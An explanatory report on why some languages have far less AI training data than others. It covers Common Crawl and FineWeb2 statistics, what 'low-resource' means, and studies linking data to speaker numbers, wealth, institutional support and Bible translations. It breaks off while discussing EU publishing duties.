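# Why some languages have far less digital training data than others: institutional support, investment and policy neglect

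## How languages are represented in AI training data

An AI language model learns a language from training data, which is mostly text and sometimes recordings. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and some have thousands of times more of this data than others. English has trillions of words of usable text on the web. Amharic, the mother tongue of some 35 million people, mostly in Ethiopia, has a few hundred million words, and most languages have almost none.

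Speaker numbers explain only part of why some languages have less training data than others. About 370,000 people speak Icelandic, far fewer than speak Amharic, yet one of the largest open collections of web text holds seven times as many words of Icelandic as of Amharic. Much of the rest has to do with which languages schools teach, which ones governments and broadcasters publish in, and which ones somebody pays to digitise.

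### What goes into a training set

Most of a training set comes from web crawls, which are automated copies of many web pages. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes the main public collection and adds new crawls through the year. Raw crawl data is full of menus, adverts and duplicates, so developers clean it before training on it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe one such cleaning process in full in *FineWeb2*. They took 96 of Common Crawl's crawls, the latest from April 2024, removed addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, and extracted plain text from the page code. They then used software to guess each document's language. Next, they removed near-copies and documents that failed rough quality tests, such as those with too much repetition or almost none of the language's most common words. Finally, they repeated some of the remaining documents, favouring those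 whose original number of copies on the web tended to indicate decent text. The resulting dataset contains 5 billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script. It excludes English, which an earlier dataset, FineWeb, already covered.

Developers add Wikipedia, books, news archives and government documents to the web crawl. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian models, describes a text corpus of 92.4 billion words, of which 88.9% came from the web, 9.1% from institutions and public administration, and 2.0% from literature and encyclopedias. The balance is very different in small languages because they have so little ordinary web text. In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia.

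A model can learn to continue a sentence from plain text alone, but other abilities usually require specially prepared data. Parallel text, which is the same content in two languages matched sentence by sentence, helps with translation. Annotated data is text or speech that people have labelled, for example with grammatical tags or judgments about which of two answers is better. Speech recognition needs recordings with transcripts.

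Persian has a fairly large amount of training data. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) lists a million Persian-English sentence pairs from literary translations, another 550,000 lines of film subtitles, and almost 30,000 sentences labelled to show who did what to whom. Yoruba, a language of Nigeria, Benin and Togo with over 30 million speakers, has much less. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *LORELEI Yoruba Representative Language Pack* contains 7.2 million words, 810,000 of them with English translations. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, a collection of volunteers' recordings, has 9.1 hours of Yoruba from 132 people.

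These numbers are small compared with the amount of text used to train a large model. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words produced by a program called a tokenizer, and large training datasets now contain trillions of them. The Japanese project behind the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) aimed for about 20 trillion tokens in Japanese, English, Chinese, Korean and computer code. Token counts are a poor way to compare languages, though, because they depend on the tokenizer. *Neurograf v1* notes that a tokenizer built around English and one built for Romanian give quite different totals for the same Romanian document. Word counts also have problems, but they are smaller.

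Evidence suggests that the amount of training data in a particular language matters a lot, even though one model can learn from many languages at once. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models by having them translate English text into 29 languages and back, then comparing the result with the original. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. A tenfold increase in share therefore goes with roughly the same improvement whether it is from 0.001% to 0.01% or from 0.1% to 1%.

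A correlation like this cannot isolate the cause, because AI companies also give languages with plenty of web text more attention in later training and testing, which would produce a similar pattern. The disadvantage of having little data is shrinking with each generation of models, but it is still large, and it is the main reason the amount of text in a language matters outside linguistics.

### Common Crawl's language table

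Most discussions of how languages are represented in training data start with Common Crawl's breakdown of its crawls by language. Common Crawl (2024) explains that a program called CLD2, which can recognise 160 languages, reports up to three for each HTML page, and the page is counted under the first. The percentages are therefore shares of pages by main detected language, and a page with one line of text counts as much as a page with ten thousand words. PDFs and other non-HTML documents are not counted.

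The shares below come from two crawls in 2026. Most are from a March crawl and appear in Burkert and colleagues' paper alongside estimates of native and non-native speakers combined. The figures for Gujarati and Amharic are from an August crawl and appear in Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated digest of Common Crawl's table. The digest counts only native speakers.

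| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 |
| French | 310 | 4.61 |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 |
| Gujarati | 65.5 (native) | 0.0127 |
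| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 |
| Amharic | 35 (native) | 0.0046 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001 |

Tamil and Basque have the same share of AI training data, although Tamil has over a hundred times as many speakers. Polish has nearly twice Indonesian's share with a fifth as many speakers. There are more than 3,000 English pages for every page in Gujarati.

Some of the smallest figures are probably too low. Burkert and colleagues warn that CLD2 tends to miss pages in non-Latin scripts, which would affect Amharic and Gujarati as well as the languages they tested. CLD2 has no label for the great majority of the world's languages, so they cannot appear in the table.

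Keenable's digest counts 122 language labels that each make up less than 0.1% of pages, and estimates that these languages have roughly 1.7 billion native speakers in total. The program behind that estimate found sources for the speaker numbers of only seven of the 122, which together come to about 114 million people, and took the rest from a separate mapping. The total is therefore rough, but its order of magnitude is believable because Gujarati, Tamil, Tagalog and Amharic alone have about a quarter of a billion speakers.

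Prepared datasets are even more skewed toward English than crawled web pages are. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compared Common Crawl with the datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. By its figures, English speakers are 18.5% of the world's speakers, but English makes up 42.1% of crawled pages and 57.4% of the volume of shared datasets. Arabic has 4.1% of speakers, but 0.7% of pages and 0.2% of dataset volume. Chinese has 14.3% of speakers, but 5.6% of pages and 1.0% of dataset volume.

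### How much of the web is English?

Published estimates of English's share of the web range from about a fifth to about half. W3Techs, a service that surveys the technology of websites, reports in *Usage of content languages broken down by top level domains* (2026) that English is the language of 49.7% of websites whose language it could determine. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, reports in *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026) that English accounts for 20.08% of web pages.

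Writers on the subject often don't distinguish websites from pages. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, for instance, puts English at "nearly half of global URLs". URLs are the addresses of individual pages, but the figure is closer to W3Techs' count of whole sites than to any of the page counts.

The difference matters because of multilingual sites. If a company offers its site in English and six other languages, a survey that files the site under English misses the other six, while a survey of language versions records one English version out of seven. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) argues that earlier methods ignored multilingual sites and so favoured English.

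OBDILCI finds that 33.7% of the million most visited sites are multilingual, with an average of seven languages each. At that rate, a hundred of the most visited sites would have about 302 language versions. English has 22% of the pages on these sites, so if all versions are about equally large, 66 of the 302 are in English. About two in three popular sites would then have an English version, more than the half that W3Techs reports, so the two surveys do not really contradict each other on these sites.

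By the same calculation, only about a third of sites on the web as a whole have an English version, so the change of unit explains only part of the gap. The rest must come from the choice of sites or from errors in OBDILCI's whole-web figures, some of which are estimates. The choice of sites can make a large difference. Chinese accounts for 19% of pages on the whole web in OBDILCI's data, but under 3% on the most visited sites.

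W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) also needs some caution. English rises from 51.2% in 2018 to 63.6% in 2022 and falls to 49.3% by 2025. German drops from 6.0% in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022, then recovers to 5.6%. A change in the sample or the detection software seems likelier than two thirds of the German web disappearing and coming back.

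Common Crawl's figure of 41% of pages in English is a better starting point for estimating training data than either survey, because developers train on what the crawl collected. Using different software, Penedo and colleagues found that about 40% of documents passed their test for English. English's share of words is probably much larger. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* estimates the English dataset FineWeb at 11.5 trillion words, while Hugging Face's *fineweb 2* (2025) puts all the other languages together at almost 3 trillion, which would make English about four fifths of the combined text. This comparison somewhat overstates English's share, because duplicates were removed only within each crawl for FineWeb but across all 96 crawls for FineWeb2.

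OBDILCI's figures also suggest how much text Common Crawl misses. OBDILCI estimates that 3.65% of all web pages are in Arabic, compared with 0.65% of pages in Common Crawl. For Tagalog, the figures are 0.76% and 0.010%. If these estimates are roughly right, a large part of what people publish in these languages is missing from the main public source of training data. Common Crawl has acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and has started projects to widen its coverage.

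### Words per speaker

Page shares are a poor measure of how much text a language has. FineWeb2's word counts are a better one, and dividing them by the number of speakers adjusts for population. Dutch has 74.6 billion words in the dataset, and *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) gives the number of Dutch speakers as 24 million, which works out to about 3,100 words per speaker. The other rows use the speaker numbers from the table above.

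| Language | Words in FineWeb2 | Speakers (millions) | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 1.70 billion | 0.37 | 4,600 |
| Dutch | 74.6 billion | 24 | 3,100 |
| Basque | 712 million | 0.75 | 950 |
| Indonesian | 60.3 billion | 200 | 300 |
| Tamil | 1.94 billion | 85 | 23 |
| Gujarati | 934 million | 65.5 | 14 |
| Amharic | 240 million | 35 | 7 |

Indonesian has almost as much training data as Dutch in total, but a tenth as much per speaker. Gujarati has less than a two-hundredth as much per speaker as Dutch, and Amharic has only seven words per speaker.

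The speaker numbers are not strictly comparable. The Indonesian number includes many people who learned the language at school, and counting only native speakers would raise its per-speaker figure. Including second-language speakers of Amharic would lower the Amharic figure even further. Word counts also differ because some languages express in one word what Dutch expresses in three or four. But correcting for these differences would not come close to eliminating the 450-fold gap between Dutch and Amharic.

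Many languages with tens of millions of speakers have too little text to appear in the published list of FineWeb2's 80 largest entries. Javanese and Yoruba are missing, as is Somali, which has about as many speakers as Dutch. *SomaliWeb v1* finds some 505 million tokens of Somali in another large multilingual collection, or about 20 per speaker, and notes that nobody had released a documented single-language corpus for Somali or its neighbours in the Horn of Africa. Akpobi (2025) drew on 13 selected sources to build a Yoruba corpus of just over 30 million tokens, or around one per speaker.

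FineWeb2 has 35 billion words of Romanian, but *Neurograf v1* assembled 92 billion by targeting Romanian specifically. A dedicated effort can evidently more than double the amount of text collected, at least where a national web and a public administration have already produced it. Most languages have far less text in FineWeb2, where only 203 of the 1,868 language-script combinations have at least 10,000 documents.

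### What "low-resource" means

Researchers call languages with little digital training data "low-resource", but the term has several meanings. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 research papers from 2017 to 2023. Some used the term for social and political conditions, such as a language's absence from schools, government and the media, or a lack of money for collecting data. Others used it for a shortage of speakers, linguists, engineers or computers. The most common meaning was a shortage of data, grammatical descriptions, software and other things made from or for the language. A fourth theme, which appeared across the other three, was whether speakers have any say in what others build for them.

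Even papers that use data as the criterion differ on which kind of data they mean. Lack of *labelled* data was the most frequent criterion in the review, at 39.8%, while lack of digitised text accounted for 1.7%.

The review's examples, Cherokee and Kalaallisut, fall into the same class by quantity of data. About 2,000 people speak Cherokee, and the language catalogue Ethnologue rates it as endangered. Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers and is the official language of Greenland. Yet Cherokee has better digital support. A programme to increase the supply of text would have to work quite differently for each language, because only Kalaallisut is used to run a government.

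Numerical thresholds have not produced much agreement on which languages are low-resource. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.1% of Common Crawl, which makes Tamil, Urdu, Marathi, Telugu and Swahili low-resource. Bengali is in the middle group under this rule but in the low group in MultiJail, a set of test questions listed in the same paper. Burkert and colleagues place Tamil in their middle tier, partly because of its institutional support. They keep Arabic in the top tier, despite its smaller share of pages than Czech, because AI companies invest in it directly.

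Mortazavi and colleagues propose calling Persian "annotation-scarce" instead of "low-resource", because it has some 40 billion words in FineWeb2 but lacks labelled data in particular fields, such as clinical text. They argue that a language may need more text collected, annotators to label existing text, or a licence for a corpus that nobody can get hold of, and that using one term for all three cases hides which of these it needs.

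The best-known attempt to replace the two-way split with a scale dates from 2020, when Pratik Joshi and colleagues sorted languages into six classes by their labelled and unlabelled data:

| Class | Name | Data at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Almost none of either kind |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some unlabelled text, hardly any labelled data |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small amount of labelled data |
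| 3 | The Rising Stars | Much unlabelled text, too little labelled data |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Much unlabelled text, a fair amount of labelled data |
| 5 | The Winners | Plenty of both |

Researchers still cite the classes, and Penedo and colleagues used them to pick a varied set of test languages, but they are out of date. Joshi and colleagues measured unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia articles, which made sense before developers trained on most of the public web. Their labelled data came from the catalogues of distributors such as the Linguistic Data Consortium. The classes' lasting contribution was to separate labelled from unlabelled data. A broader working definition fits current usage better. Under it, a language is low-resource if it has little usable data, few tools or few trained specialists, however many people speak it.

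### From speakers to training set

Text in a language passes through several steps before a model learns from it, and each can reduce the amount available. People have to learn to write the language, which depends mostly on whether schools teach it. They need reasons to write it in public, and institutions that publish in it, such as newspapers, ministries, parliaments, churches and broadcasters. Where few others publish, one institution can supply a large part of the total. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, against 0.2% of Chinese ones. Writers also need fonts, keyboards and software that can handle the script, and somebody has to pay to scan and transcribe whatever exists only on paper or tape. The text must then be on the open web, where a crawler can find it, and in a format that the crawler collects. Language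 identification software has to recognise the language, which it often fails to do for small languages, and the text has to pass quality filters. Finally, developers choose which languages to include, and Penedo and colleagues observe that commercial and open projects alike often choose only those that already have the most text.

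## What predicts how much data a language has

Several research groups have compared thousands of languages to find out which ones get data and AI tools. The main possible explanations are how many people speak a language, how rich its speakers are, and whether schools and governments use it. All three are correlated with having more data, but they are also correlated with each other, which makes it hard to tell how much each one matters.

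### Speaker numbers

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,003 languages and includes the number of AI models for each one on Hugging Face. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of speaker numbers and model counts. The slope is 0.312, so a language with ten times as many speakers has about twice as many models (10^0.312 ≈ 2.05). A language would need about 1,600 times as many speakers to have ten times as many models.

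The shallow slope is not very surprising, because one model can serve any number of people. A language of 100 million speakers doesn't need ten times as many models as a language of 10 million. The loose fit is more informative. Speaker numbers account for about 30% of the variation in model counts on this scale (R² = 0.304), and languages of similar size can have very different numbers of models. The result is similar without the largest languages. Removing the 20 most spoken lowered the slope only to 0.285 and the R² to 0.263.

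The line covers 1,732 languages, presumably because a language with no models cannot be plotted on a logarithmic scale. It therefore describes differences among languages that already have models, and does not explain why most languages have none.

Occhini and colleagues compare Breton with Igbo. Breton, a Celtic language of western France, has at most a few hundred thousand speakers, while Igbo has about 30 million, mostly in Nigeria. With over a hundred times as many speakers, Igbo should have at least four times as many models according to the fitted line, but Breton is much better served for its size. More generally, most of the languages they class as over-resourced for their number of speakers are in Europe, and the vast majority of the under-resourced ones are in Africa.

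AI resources are also extremely concentrated. The study reports Gini coefficients of 0.910 and 0.966 for their distribution across languages, where 0 means every language has the same amount and values near 1 mean a single language has almost everything. A coefficient of 0.910 would result if 9% of languages shared all the resources equally and the rest had none. For 0.966, the share would be 3.4%. The concentration persists when the researchers count only models and datasets made for a single language.

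When Occhini and colleagues ranked languages by number of models, the counts followed one line for roughly the first hundred languages and a different one after that, with the change near rank 116. This may reflect how developers build multilingual systems. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) list the language coverage of major text collections and models, and six of those released between 2020 and 2023 cover between 99 and 120 languages each. Developers who build on any of these six get much the same hundred or so languages, and the remaining languages need separate projects. Occhini and colleagues also searched 7,417 research papers for tests of model quality and found that, beyond rank 196, a language is more likely than not to have none.

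ABAQUS is an index that scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on their coverage in text collections, models, tests, parallel text, grammars and dictionaries. Almost three quarters of the languages score below 10. The rank correlation between score and number of speakers is 0.456, so the relationship is also moderate on this independent measure, with a lot of scatter.

Some of the scatter comes from how data is labelled. Malay scores only 24 although the index gives it about 250 million speakers, because that figure covers all Malay varieties, including Indonesian, while researchers file most of the data under Indonesian's separate code. But labelling cannot explain why languages such as Basque and Welsh score far higher than their populations would suggest. Massoud and Ahmadi attribute this to dedicated work by institutions and communities.

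### Wealth

The World Bank observes that languages of poorer countries are underrepresented online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Five years earlier, in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) tested whether money predicts attention to a language better than its number of users does. They counted the papers that mention each language in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, and tried to predict the counts from the number of users and the gross domestic product (GDP) associated with them.

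Nobody publishes GDP by language, so the researchers estimated it. They gave each language a share of a country's GDP equal to its speakers' share of the population. For example, Nahuatl's 1.7 million speakers are about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so Nahuatl gets 1.3% of Mexico's GDP of roughly $1.8 trillion, or about $23 billion.

For a language with speakers in several countries, the shares are added up. Suppose 8 million people speak a language in a country of 20 million with a GDP of $100 billion, and another 500,000 speak it in a country of 10 million with a GDP of $600 billion:

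- First country: 40% of $100 billion = $40 billion
- Second country: 5% of $600 billion = $30 billion
- GDP of the language: $70 billion

The half-million speakers in the rich country count for almost as much as the 8 million in the poor one. The method also assigns speakers of every language their country's average income. That probably overstates the figure for Nahuatl, since Indigenous people in Mexico are poorer than average.

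Under this method, a language's GDP is its number of speakers multiplied by the average income where they live. Blasi and colleagues were therefore comparing population with population times income. When GDP is the better predictor, it means that income adds information to the number of speakers, but it does not mean that speaker numbers are unimportant.

Their model had two parts, one for whether a language has any papers at all and one for how many it has. In each part they tried GDP, the number of users, or neither, and scored all nine combinations on how well they predicted languages left out of the fitting. The version with GDP in both parts did best. The version with the number of users in both parts scored 69.8 points lower, with a standard error of 13.2, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The version with neither scored 437.1 points lower than the GDP version, so the number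 of users alone gave about 84% of the improvement that GDP gave.

Blasi and colleagues tentatively concluded that the "economic prowess" of a language's users drives the technology more than demand does. They acknowledged that the two predictors are "substantially collinear", meaning they rise and fall together. None of the nine combinations put both predictors in the same part of the model, so the comparison cannot show how much a language benefits from having richer speakers when the number of speakers stays the same.

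Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, looked for the same effect in Wikipedia. They found that the logarithm of a language's number of articles had a correlation of 0.56 with the logarithm of its GDP and 0.52 with speaker numbers. Squaring these correlations shows that GDP accounts for about 31% of the variation and speaker numbers for about 27%, so income seems to add something, but not much.

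Wealth leaves some of the biggest gaps unexplained. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) contrasts Icelandic with Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers. Javanese speakers make up about a quarter of Indonesia's population, so their proportional share of the country's roughly $1.4 trillion GDP is some $350 billion. Iceland's GDP is about a tenth of that. Javanese has more speakers and a larger share of GDP, yet it has much less text in FineWeb2 than Icelandic.

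Occhini and colleagues found correlations close to zero between most measures of wealth or development and most measures of AI resources. This doesn't necessarily contradict the GDP studies, which used total GDP. Occhini and colleagues used figures such as income per person and average schooling in the region around each language's geographic centre. An Indigenous language of California is therefore assigned California's income and internet speeds, even if few of its speakers benefit from them. California has more languages without a model than any other part of the United States.

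By this count, 14.7% of the languages in Nigeria are covered by at least one model, compared with 14% of those in the United States and 6.8% of those in Australia. Being spoken in a rich country evidently does little for a language that the country's institutions do not use. Income still has some predictive value. In a regression that also controlled for language family, country and continent, a combined measure of development and internet access predicted the number of models about as well as a combined measure of existing AI resources.

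A related pattern appears in image data. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) finds that countries with a larger share of GDP also tend to have a larger share of the material in five datasets of captioned images. The finding is about which countries appear in the data, regardless of the captions' language, so it supports a general link between money and visibility more than a specific link between money and the amount of text in a language.

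### Institutional support

Ranathunga and de Silva sorted 6,420 languages by both size and status, using Ethnologue's categories, which makes it possible to look at institutions more directly. A large language has more than a million users, a medium one between 10,000 and a million, and a small one fewer than 10,000. An institutional language is one that schools, government or mass media sustain. A stable language has no support from formal institutions, but children still normally learn it at home.

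The table combines their counts for Wikipedia and Common Crawl from late 2021. It leaves out endangered and extinct languages.

| Size and status | Languages | With a Wikipedia (%) | In Common Crawl's statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, institutional | 217 | 66.8 | 46.1 |
| Large, stable | 133 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| Medium, institutional | 208 | 22.1 | 9.1 |
| Medium, stable | 1,700 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
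| Small, institutional | 28 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Small, stable | 1,168 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Languages with institutional support do much better in every size class. A medium-sized language with institutional support is more likely to have a Wikipedia than a large language without it. A larger number of users cannot explain that result, since every large language has more users than any medium-sized one.

The comparison still has weaknesses. The institutional languages in the large class include English, Chinese and Spanish, so they probably have more speakers on average than the stable ones, and those speakers may be richer. The Common Crawl column also reflects gaps in its language-detection software, since detectors are easier to build for languages that already have plenty of text.

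Another finding by Ranathunga and de Silva suggests that institutional support is often not enough. They examined the languages in Google's mBERT and Facebook's XLM-R, the most popular multilingual models at the time. Just over half of the large institutional languages that both models left out were African. Of the included languages that were not both large and institutional, three quarters were European. A language used in schools or government was thus less likely to be included if it was African. That could be due to less money, less text, or less interest from the companies.

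In a more recent check, Massoud and Ahmadi compared their scores with EGIDS, a scale that runs from 0 for international languages to 10 for extinct ones and reflects both institutional use and whether children still learn the language. The correlation was −0.445, almost exactly as strong as the one with speaker numbers. It is negative because lower numbers on the scale mean stronger languages. Widely spoken languages also tend to have more institutional support, so the two correlations partly measure the same thing.

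### Bible translations

One of the strongest predictors in Occhini and colleagues' study is whether a language has a Bible. They used an automatic procedure to select predictors of the number of models, while allowing for language family, country and continent. Four of the selected predictors had statistically significant effects:

| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Has a Bible translation | 3.287 | 0.358 |
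| Number of speakers | 1.690 | 0.148 |
| Data in XEUS, a speech collection | 1.232 | 0.151 |
| Data in OPUS, a collection of parallel text | 0.974 | 0.202 |

The Bible coefficient is nearly twice the one for speakers, but the two may not be directly comparable. If the researchers left the Bible variable as yes or no instead of standardizing it, its coefficient represents the full difference between having no Bible and having one, while the coefficient for speakers represents a change of one standard deviation. A yes-or-no variable has a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so the Bible effect per standard deviation would be at most about 1.6, roughly the same as the effect of speaker numbers.

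That would still be a large effect for a single book, but it is plausible. For many languages the Bible is the only long text online, and because it has the same verses in every language, developers can use it as parallel text. A translation also indicates that somebody has settled on a way to write the language. Missionary organisations produced many of these translations for religious reasons, in places where governments and companies had little interest in the language. The Bible result is therefore some evidence that an organised effort can increase a language's digital presence without official status or a high GDP.

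However, translators do not pick languages at random. They may prefer languages that linguists have already described, or whose speakers have active churches and some literacy, and these traits could also attract developers. The regression controls for speaker numbers but cannot rule out all such differences.

The researchers also included institutional status as a variable, but it is not among the four significant predictors. This does not show that institutions have no effect. If schools and governments help a language mainly by producing text and recordings, and the regression already includes the amount of text and recordings, the effect of institutions will appear under those variables instead. A study of whether rain helps crops would have the same problem if it adjusted for soil moisture. To estimate the total effect of institutions, researchers would have to leave out the data that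 institutions help to produce.

### The EQUATE readiness index

Occhini and colleagues used their data to build EQUATE, an index of how feasible it would be to develop AI for each language. It combines existing AI resources, digital infrastructure such as internet access, and social and economic conditions. CHIA, an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge, presents the index as a way for funders and policymakers to find "underutilised capacity".

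The researchers used experts' rankings of the individual factors to set the weights. The 20 experts on technology adoption ranked a language's institutional status first among social and economic factors, ahead of speaker numbers, and GDP sixth. These rankings are informed opinion, separate from the statistical evidence.

EQUATE takes a weighted geometric mean of the factors within each of the three areas, then takes the geometric mean of the three results. A single low value pulls a geometric mean down more than it would an ordinary average. A language scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in the three areas would have an ordinary average of 0.63, but a geometric mean of only 0.43. The index then reduces the score further if certain yes-or-no conditions are not met.

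More than a thousand languages beyond those already well served have the foundations for AI development. Of these, 597 have fewer than three models or other language technologies, and most of them are in Africa and Asia. Occhini and colleagues think investment could achieve the most in these 597 languages. The foundations range from web text and parallel text to grammars, archives of recordings and the work of communities trying to preserve their language.

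The study also identifies languages that have little digital text despite favorable conditions. One is Darija, or Moroccan Arabic, which more than 90% of Morocco's roughly 40 million people speak. The researchers blame a preference for developing technology for standard or prestigious varieties, in this case Modern Standard Arabic. A shortage of speakers or poor infrastructure would not explain the lack of Darija text.

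The figure of 597 depends on the readiness threshold the researchers chose, and some of the data are rough. Many indicators describe the area around a language's centre point or its whole country, which can be misleading for a poor minority in a rich region. When a region had no figure, the researchers used the average of the country's other regions or, failing that, the value from a country at a similar level of development. They also stress that a high readiness score does not mean that speakers want the technology, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

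### Are there 2,000 "Invisible Giants"?

Khanna and Li make a much larger claim about neglected languages. They scored 7,613 languages on vitality, which combines the number of first-language speakers with the EGIDS rating, and on "digitality", which combines presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, Hugging Face and language archives. They then divided the languages into four groups:

| Group | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages (%) |
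|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | High | High | 33 |
| Digital Echoes | Low | High | 6 |
| Fading Voices | Low | Low | 36 |
| Invisible Giants | High | Low | 27 |

Khanna and Li's method does not support their description of the Invisible Giants, about 2,000 languages, as having "millions of active speakers". It requires only that a language's vitality be above the median, and the median language is small. In Ranathunga and de Silva's list, 3,690 of the 6,420 languages, or 57%, have fewer than 10,000 users. A language with several thousand speakers whose children all learn it at home could easily count as an Invisible Giant.

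Ranathunga and de Silva list only 364 languages with more than a million users, so there cannot be 2,000 with millions each. Elsewhere, Khanna and Li describe the 2,000 languages as "collectively spoken by millions", which is true but a much weaker claim.

The shares in the table also do not fit the method as described. Strongholds and Invisible Giants together make up 60% of the languages, but no more than half of any group can be above its own median. The paper refers to zero lines when discussing its charts, so the researchers may have divided the languages at the average score instead. That would make the threshold for an Invisible Giant even lower.

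Ranathunga and de Silva's data gives a more defensible count of large, neglected languages. Of the 364 languages with more than a million users, 192 had no Wikipedia in late 2021. This is a crude test, and some of the 192 may have had text elsewhere. But it suggests that around 200 widely spoken languages had a weak digital presence, which is a serious gap, though a tenth of the number that Khanna and Li suggest.

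Khanna and Li argue that the pattern continues colonial hierarchies, because Invisible Giants are concentrated in formerly colonised regions. Colonial rule could have had this effect, for instance by making a European language the language of schools and administration. But the same regions tend to be poorer and to have many languages per country. Khanna and Li do not try to separate these influences, and they accept that data from a single point in time cannot show what caused the pattern.

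### Telling policy apart from wealth

These studies all predict indirect measures of how much text a language has. Blasi and colleagues predict research papers, Ranathunga and de Silva predict Wikipedia articles, and Occhini and colleagues predict models. A language can do well on one measure and badly on another. Papers depend on where researchers work and what journals accept. Wikipedia article counts can be misleading because software has written most of the articles in some editions, such as the one in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines.

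Results can even change with the choice of catalogue. When Ranathunga and de Silva repeated Joshi and colleagues' six-way classification and added datasets from Hugging Face, 87 languages changed class, 84 of them upwards. Azerbaijani rose from class 1 to class 4, and Welsh from 1 to 3. The original classification listed Sinhala, the majority language of Sri Lanka, twice, in class 0 under that name and in class 1 as "Sinhalese". Any correlation with wealth or status based on a single catalogue could partly reflect which languages that catalogue covers.

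A deeper problem is that wealth and policy are closely connected. Rich states can afford schools, broadcasters and archives, and a language with a state behind it usually has all three. Japanese and German have complete institutional support and are spoken in countries with high GDPs, so researchers cannot tell from these languages whether wealth or support produced their data. Languages that have one without the other are more informative, but there are fewer of them.

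Causation may also run in the opposite direction, from text to official status. Governments often choose a language for official use because it already has a standard spelling and a body of writing. Researchers also tend to work on languages with convenient datasets, and their work produces more datasets. Occhini and colleagues give the example of Esperanto and Interlingua, two invented languages with almost no native speakers, which get disproportionate attention from AI researchers partly because clean, well-organised data are available. Academic incentives do little to correct this, since Blasi and colleagues found that papers covering more languages do not get more citations.

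Digital text is unlikely to make a country wealthy, but wealth and digital text could share an earlier cause. For example, a country that achieved mass literacy in the nineteenth century would probably have a higher income today, and also more books, newspapers and people used to writing in its language.

Comparing languages within one country would remove the effect of differences in national wealth. The GDP method assigns every language in a country the same income per person, so it can only distinguish them by their number of speakers. If Javanese has much less text per speaker than Indonesian, for example, national income cannot be the reason, but the use of Indonesian in schools and government could be. The comparison would still need to account for income differences between the groups and for the many Javanese speakers who also write in Indonesian.

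Comparing speakers of the same language across a border is another way to test whether institutional support matters. Basque is an official language in part of Spain but not in France, and both countries are rich. If support matters, Basque speakers in Spain should produce more text per person than those in France. The two groups might also differ in other ways, such as the share who use the language every day, though policy could also cause that difference.

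The most convincing evidence would come from following languages over time. If a government introduces a language into its schools, text in that language should then grow faster than text in similar languages whose status did not change. Researchers could also check whether the growth began before the reform, which would suggest that the reform followed the language's success. Wikipedia records the date of every edit, and Occhini and colleagues have used archived monthly copies of Hugging Face's language pages to track models and datasets. Historical records of language status are harder to find. Ranathunga and de Silva could not test whether growth in Wikipedia affects a language's rating in Ethnologue because they had no access to past ratings.

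Such a study would need to cover many years, because a child who starts learning to write a language at six may not publish anything in it for another ten or fifteen years. But a new government website or a digitised newspaper archive can add text within months. Finding no effect a few years after a school reform would therefore be weak evidence that schooling doesn't increase the amount of text, while finding none after a large digitisation project would be much stronger evidence that the project had failed.

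## Parliaments, broadcasters and churches as sources of text

Some institutions publish in a language because a law or mission requires it, whether or not anyone would pay for the text. In many smaller languages, these institutions produce much of the carefully edited writing. The European Union publishes under such requirements on an unusually large scale. It also changed its rules for Irish and kept counts of the text before and after, which provide evidence over time that a comparison across thousands of languages cannot.

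### How a duty to publish becomes training data

Machine translation researchers began using parliamentary records early because other sources of parallel text were scarce. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015), a set of lecture notes, cites an estimate that translations make up only about 3% of the titles published in English each year. The law requires the Canadian parliament to keep its proceedings in both English and French, and researchers trained early translation systems on them.

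In the EU, a 1958 regulation requires regulations and other documents of general application to be "drafted in the official languages", of which there are now 24 (Ellinides, 2026, *Empowering Europe with Language Data for European AI*). Citizens also have the right to write to EU bodies in any of these languages and get a reply in the same language.

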